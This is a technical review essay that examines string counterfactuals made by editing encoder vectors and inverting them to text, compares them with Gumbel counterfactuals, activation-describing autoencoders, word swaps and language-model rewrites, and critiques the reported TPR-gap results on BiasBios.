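Avitan and colleagues point out that nobody knows how gender influenced the writing of these biographies, so their evaluation relies on signs people commonly associate with gender. They propose a controlled test on synthetic texts. For example, a researcher could generate biographies in which gender determines the pronoun and hobby but has no influence on the profession. The correct counterfactual would then be known, and any change of profession would be an error.

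### Interventions and counterfactuals

Two of the four authors, Shauli Ravfogel and Ryan Cotterell, have also questioned how researchers use the word "counterfactual". Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, start from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning:

- Association concerns patterns in what one observes, such as whether biographies with "she" mention nursing more often.
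- Intervention concerns what happens in general after a change, such as what kinds of biographies a model writes once someone has edited it.
- A counterfactual concerns one past event, such as what a particular biography would have been if the edit had already been in place when the model wrote it.

Editing a model and generating new text answers only the second kind of question. Language models usually choose words at random from a probability distribution, so a new text can differ from the old one by chance alone. Answering the third kind requires repeating the same chance events with the edited model.

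Ravfogel and colleagues do this with the Gumbel-max trick. A model assigns a score to every possible next token. Adding independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each score, and choosing the token with the highest total, gives exactly the model's usual probabilities. All the chance is now in the noise, which can be reused:

w̃ₜ = argmax over w of [ ℓ̃ₜ(w) + uₜ(w) ]

Here ℓ̃ₜ(w) is the edited model's score for token w at position t, and uₜ(w) is the noise from the original run. Suppose the original model gives "he" a score of 1 and "she" a score of 0, and the noise is 0.2 and 0.9. The totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the model outputs "he". If an edit changes both scores to 0.5, the totals become 0.7 and 1.4, and the counterfactual word is "she". With noise of 1.5 and 0.2, "he" would have had the higher total both before and after the edit.

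The noise behind an existing text is unknown, so Ravfogel and colleagues sample noise values under which the original model would have written exactly that text, then run the edited model with the same values. The resulting counterfactual depends on the choice of Gumbel noise. Other mechanisms can produce the same probabilities before and after every edit and still give different counterfactuals, so we cannot tell from the model's outputs alone which is right.

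By this standard, string counterfactuals do not reach the third level. Nobody has a model of the chance events behind a human-written biography, and the method holds fixed only what the edited vector retains. Avitan and colleagues say that they use causal language informally. However, the Gumbel method cannot replace theirs, because it requires a model that generates text, and an encoder like GTR-base only produces vectors.

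The Gumbel method provides separate evidence about side effects. Ravfogel and colleagues prompted models with the first five words of Wikipedia sentences unrelated to the edits and generated 500 continuations for each edit. An edit without side effects would leave these continuations unchanged. The most precise technique was MEMIT, which changes a stored fact by adjusting some of the model's weights. The texts from before and after a MEMIT edit still differed by 10–15% in edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other.

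MEMIT was less precise on the fact it was meant to change. After an edit meant to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome, 54.6% of the counterfactuals placed the museum in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. Other facts changed too. In one sentence, the Louvre's founding date moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope. This is partly because the model writes one word at a time, so each changed word influences all the later ones.

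Avitan and colleagues also used MiMiC to steer the output of two text-generating models from male to female, after fitting it on professors' biographies. None of the five random samples from GPT2-XL changed from male to female. One professor of education became a microbiologist but remained "he", and a neuroscientist called "she" in the original became "he". MiMiC changed pronouns much more successfully in the encoder experiments, but in both settings it also changed people's fields of work.

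### Describing vectors in words

Several newer methods translate a language model's activations, the vectors it computes while processing text, into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. One describes an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild. The descriptions often contain false details but usually get the theme right. For example, one might name a king from the right dynasty whom the text never mentions. Vec2text has a similar weakness with digits and places.

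These descriptions can also be applied directly to a change. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined activations as in "king − man + woman". At the most informative position, 80–87% of the descriptions named the expected word ("queen" in this example), and almost none named the subtracted word. Given an autoencoder for the encoder that produced a biography's vector, one could likewise subtract the original vector from the edited vector and describe the difference. The description would summarize the edit, whereas a string counterfactual shows the edit's effect on one text.

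The describing model can add its own knowledge to a description, just as the inverter might add the nurse. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, for some tasks, descriptions of activations added nothing to what the describing model could work out from the input text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims by changing the method, but found that long training can worsen results on some auditing tasks.

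De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, train a model to write example texts whose activations point in a given direction, instead of describing the direction. Anyone can check a text by running it through the original model and measuring how closely its activations match the direction. In one test, a language model read eight texts for each steering vector and had to pick the vector's concept from ten candidates. It chose correctly for 95.8% of the vectors, compared with 92.8% for a natural language autoencoder and 61.4% for the best-matching passages from a large collection of web text.

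## Training classifiers on the counterfactual texts

Avitan and colleagues also use string counterfactuals as training data for a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a biography. A classifier trained on BiasBios alone learns to use gender as a clue, because some professions in the dataset are mostly male and others mostly female. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, report that the training portion contains 13,064 male and 8,105 female attorneys, and 173 male and 973 female paralegals.

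Suppose that the wording of a biography, leaving gender aside, is 20 times as common among paralegals as among attorneys. The best prediction still depends on gender:

| Training data | Attorneys per paralegal (men, women) | Chance of paralegal if a man | Chance of paralegal if a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 76, 8 | 21% | 71% |
| With perfect counterfactuals added | 18, 18 | 52% | 52% |

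Given the same evidence, an accurate classifier trained on the original data labels a man an attorney and a woman a paralegal. It therefore misses many male paralegals and misses more female attorneys than male ones.

The second row illustrates counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a counterfactual of every biography to the training data under the same profession label. Each profession then contains as many men as women. Matton and colleagues express the effect of gender as a constant added to the classifier's log-odds:

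log-odds(paralegal) = c + λ(s)

λ(s) = log [ P(s | paralegal) / P(s | attorney) ]

Here s is the person's gender and c is the log-odds from the work-related content alone. The formula assumes that, within a profession, this content does not depend on gender. With the original counts, λ is 0.80 for women and −1.41 for men. With perfect counterfactuals, λ is zero for both, so the classifier gains nothing from using gender. The argument requires every counterfactual to switch the gender and keep the profession, but string counterfactuals sometimes leave the gender unchanged or alter the profession.

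### The TPR gap

A classifier's true positive rate (TPR) for a profession is the share of that profession's members it recognises. The TPR gap combines the differences between men and women over all n professions, 28 in BiasBios:

gap(y) = TPR(men, y) − TPR(women, y)

TPR gap = √[ (1/n) Σ gap(y)² ]

Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of male surgeons and 70% of female surgeons, but 60% of male nurses and 80% of female nurses. The male-minus-female gaps are +10 and −20 points. Their average, −5, understates the size of the gaps because they partly cancel. Their root mean square is √((100 + 400)/2), or about 15.8. The two measures can also differ widely in practice. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), the language model Llama-3.1 has an overall gap of 6.05 points on a reduced version of BiasBios, but a root-mean-square gap of 28.50.

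The measure gives every profession equal weight, however few members it has. Going by the counts above, the development set should contain only about 26 male paralegals, so misclassifying one more of them would change that profession's gap by about four points. Squaring also prevents random errors from cancelling out, so even an unbiased classifier would usually score above zero.

### The published results

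The classifier is a log-linear layer on top of roberta-base, a different language model from the GTR-base encoder behind the counterfactuals. Avitan and colleagues trained three classifiers per condition from different random seeds. Each made ten passes over texts cut to 64 tokens, and they kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The table gives the averages, in percent for accuracy and F1 (which combines precision and recall) and in percentage points for the gap:

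| Training texts | Accuracy | F1 | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 86.42 | 79.63 | 14.27 |
| Reconstructions only | 81.52 | 72.08 | 13.69 |
| Originals without explicit gender words | 85.33 | 77.75 | 11.22 |
| Originals and LEACE counterfactuals | 86.59 | 81.80 | 12.95 |
| Originals and MiMiC counterfactuals | 86.12 | 80.92 | 12.13 |
| Originals and MiMiC+ counterfactuals | 85.76 | 80.31 | 10.59 |

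All three kinds of counterfactual narrow the gap, and MiMiC+ narrows it by about a quarter while costing 0.7 points of accuracy.

LEACE probably helps least because its texts do not balance the genders. Annotators saw about 30% of them as describing women, whichever gender the original had. Adding such texts raises the share of women among surgeons from 14.6% to about 22%, and would lower a 90% share in another profession to about 60%. This only halves the differences between professions. MiMiC and MiMiC+ usually switch the gender, so adding their texts brings each profession close to an even split.

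Avitan and colleagues write that augmentation improves fairness even more than removing explicit gender words. In their table, this is true only of MiMiC+. Deleting pronouns and similar words gives a gap of 11.22, lower than with LEACE or MiMiC, and requires no encoder or inverter, though it reduces accuracy slightly more.

The claim fitted the results in the first version, *What Changed?*, better. There, MiMiC and MiMiC+ reached gaps of 10.98 and 10.04, compared with 11.9 for the baseline of removing gender words. The May 2024 versions, including *Natural Language Counterfactuals through Representation Surgery* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024), misprint 11.9 as "01.19", which would make the baseline far better than everything else. They also give the baseline a standard deviation of 0.86, so MiMiC's lead was only about one standard deviation.

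MiMiC+'s 0.63-point lead in the published version is also uncertain. The table gives a standard deviation of 0.0 for every accuracy, though it prints other entries to two decimals. If these standard deviations were in percentage points, three separately trained classifiers would have agreed to within a few biographies out of 39,369. More likely, Avitan and colleagues multiplied the averages by 100 but not the standard deviations. The standard deviation printed for MiMiC+'s gap, 0.01, would then be about one percentage point, which is more than its lead.

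### Other explanations for the narrower gap

Augmentation balances the training data but also doubles it. With the published counts and batch size, ten passes over the original data update the classifier about 150 times, compared with about 290 for the augmented data. Extra training on paraphrases could improve the classifier regardless of which gender the paraphrases express. The F1 scores suggest that something like this happened, since all three augmented conditions score higher than the originals, and LEACE, which balances the genders least, scores highest.

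Training on both the originals and plain reconstructions would separate the two effects, but no version of the paper includes this condition. Training on reconstructions alone doesn't separate them, because the reconstructions replace the originals. Its results are also inconsistent. Compared with training on the originals, it raised the gap from 15.40 to 18.84 in the May 2024 version but lowered it from 14.27 to 13.69 in the published version.

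It is also unclear whether the classifiers were trained on some of the texts used to test them. The published version gives the same numbers of men's and women's biographies for the training data as for the word scores. The biographies behind the word scores came from the development set, and Avitan and colleagues test the classifiers on all 39,369 texts in that set. If the training biographies are the same ones, 37% of the test texts were also training texts. The accuracy is consistent with this overlap. It was 86.42% after training on 14,560 originals, compared with 82.50% in May 2024 after training on 77,711 and testing on a different portion. But the appendix also describes the training data as the entire dataset, so the counts may be wrong.

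Label noise is another problem. When an edit turns a male physician into a female nurse, the new text keeps the label "physician", so the classifier learns to predict "physician" for some women whose biographies read like those of nurses. This can help it recognise real female physicians, but can also make it mislabel some nurses. Similarly, a female nurse who becomes a male doctor keeps the label "nurse", which can help the classifier recognise male nurses. Both errors can narrow the TPR gap, so MiMiC+ may do well partly because its texts are the most stereotyped.

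The gap can also narrow without helping anyone. For example, if the recognition rate fell from 80% to 70% for male surgeons and stayed at 70% for female surgeons, the gap would disappear. Avitan and colleagues do not report separate rates for men and women, so their table does not show whether this happened.

An audit like the one in *UNMASK* (2026) could measure the label noise. *UNMASK* uses counterfactuals written by a language model to find misleading cues in text classifiers. A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 counterfactuals that another model had already approved and found that 94 had kept their label. The rate was 98% for online comments and 90% for pairs of sentences labelled by whether one follows from the other. Nobody has published such a count for string counterfactuals, and the twelve printed samples are too few to estimate a rate.

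### Editing the vectors directly

A classifier that works on vectors can use the edited vectors directly, without new text. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to the vectors that BERT, an older language model, produces for BiasBios. The TPR gap fell from 19.8 to 8.4 points and profession accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they retrained the profession classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1% but the gap rose to 15.8 points. LEACE equalizes the average vectors of men and women overall, not within each profession, so a retrained classifier can still treat male and female nurses differently.

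These figures come from another model and another training setup, so only the relative changes are worth comparing. LEACE cut the gap by 58% before retraining and by 20% after. MiMiC+ counterfactuals cut it by 26%, and removing gender words cut it by 21%. Editing vectors is therefore at least competitive with editing text, and takes much less computation. Singh and colleagues also reported that steering the vectors reduces bias in classification. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (Lemberger and Saillenfest, 2024) also leaves its counterfactuals as vectors, and uses them to explain a classifier and reduce its bias.

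The disadvantage is that the edit becomes part of the classifier, so it must be applied to every new text. MiMiC also requires knowing the person's gender each time, whereas augmentation requires the gender label only when preparing the training data.

### Swapping words and prompting a language model

The oldest way to make counterfactual training texts is to swap gendered words. In *It's All in the Name*, Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) also swapped first names, in matched pairs. They proposed replacing randomly chosen texts with their swapped versions instead of adding copies, which keeps the amount of data constant. The same design would remove one uncertainty about string counterfactuals. Avitan and colleagues do not compare their texts with word swaps, although swapping is the obvious alternative and takes little computation.

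A language model can now write the counterfactual, but there is little evidence that this works better than swapping. Karri and Mallireddy (2025), in *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems*, compared the two on short artificial sentences. Swaps reduced a gender gap from 7.2% to 0.7%, while model-written paraphrases reduced it to 1.9% but gave higher accuracy (99.1% against 95.6%). Pronouns probably carry nearly all the gender information in such sentences, so the comparison is weak evidence about biographies.

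Matton and colleagues took real biographies of attorneys and paralegals and asked the language model Claude Opus to change every sign of the person's gender and nothing else. They used a second model to judge each rewrite and checked automatically for remaining gender words and large changes in length. They discarded any rewrite that still failed after one correction.

They then trained six language models on data in which 95% of the attorneys and 5% of the paralegals were men, and tested them with the proportions reversed. The score is AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random paralegal above a random attorney as the likelier paralegal:

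| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained on the skewed data, no correction | 0.271 |
| Same models, equal average over both gender versions | 0.913 |
| Same models, average weighted by how probable each version is | 0.930 |
| Trained on gender-balanced data | 0.938 |

The uncorrected models do much worse than chance because they rely on a pattern that the test reverses. The method in the last row is close to counterfactual augmentation. There were too few real texts about male paralegals for a balanced training set, so Matton and colleagues filled the gap with Claude's rewrites. The two averaging methods need no new training, but they require rewriting every text that the model classifies.

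These results do not show that Claude's texts are better than string counterfactuals, because Matton and colleagues do not report the TPR gap. Their test also favours their own method. At most 48 of the test's 276 male paralegals come from unedited biographies of men, so Claude wrote most of the texts on which the correction succeeds. The bias is artificially strong too. Without any training on the biographies, the same six models scored 0.762 before correction, and averaging raised this only to 0.792.

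Removing gender as a clue lowers accuracy when the clue is valid. On test data with the same skew as the training data, the uncorrected models scored 0.988 and the weighted average scored 0.921. Avitan and colleagues' classifiers lose much less accuracy, partly because real biographies are less skewed and partly, perhaps, because their counterfactuals leave much of the gender bias in place.

Generated training data can also change a model in unexpected ways. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes an experiment with 89,600 BiasBios texts, balanced by gender in seven professions. Replacing half of them with deliberately biased generated texts made GPT-4o-mini recommend lower salaries for men and higher ones for women, and hire fewer men. The paper suggests this happened because the model's earlier training had made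 it sensitive to gender bias.

### When the text is worth its cost

Generating string counterfactuals takes a lot of computation. With 20 correction steps and a beam of 4, the inverter generates and encodes about 320 candidates for each biography, or about 4.7 million for the published training set. It has to repeat this for each intervention. If the only aim is a smaller TPR gap in one classifier, it makes sense to try removing gender words or editing its vectors first.

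Counterfactual texts are more useful than edited vectors when several models need the same training data, because any text classifier can learn from sentences, whereas roberta-base can't use vectors edited for GTR-base. String counterfactuals can also change subtler differences between men's and women's biographies. Claude's rewrites keep these differences because its instructions were to change only explicit signs of gender. The published experiment gives little evidence that changing them helps, since only MiMiC+ beats removing gender words, and only narrowly.

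A person can also read the texts and discard the bad ones before training, which is impossible with edited vectors. Avitan and colleagues trained on the counterfactuals without such a filter. Checks like those of Matton and colleagues could remove texts that change the profession or fail to switch the gender. Training on the remaining texts would also test the effect of label noise. If the gap stayed as narrow as before, the mislabelled nurses and physicians would not be what narrowed it.
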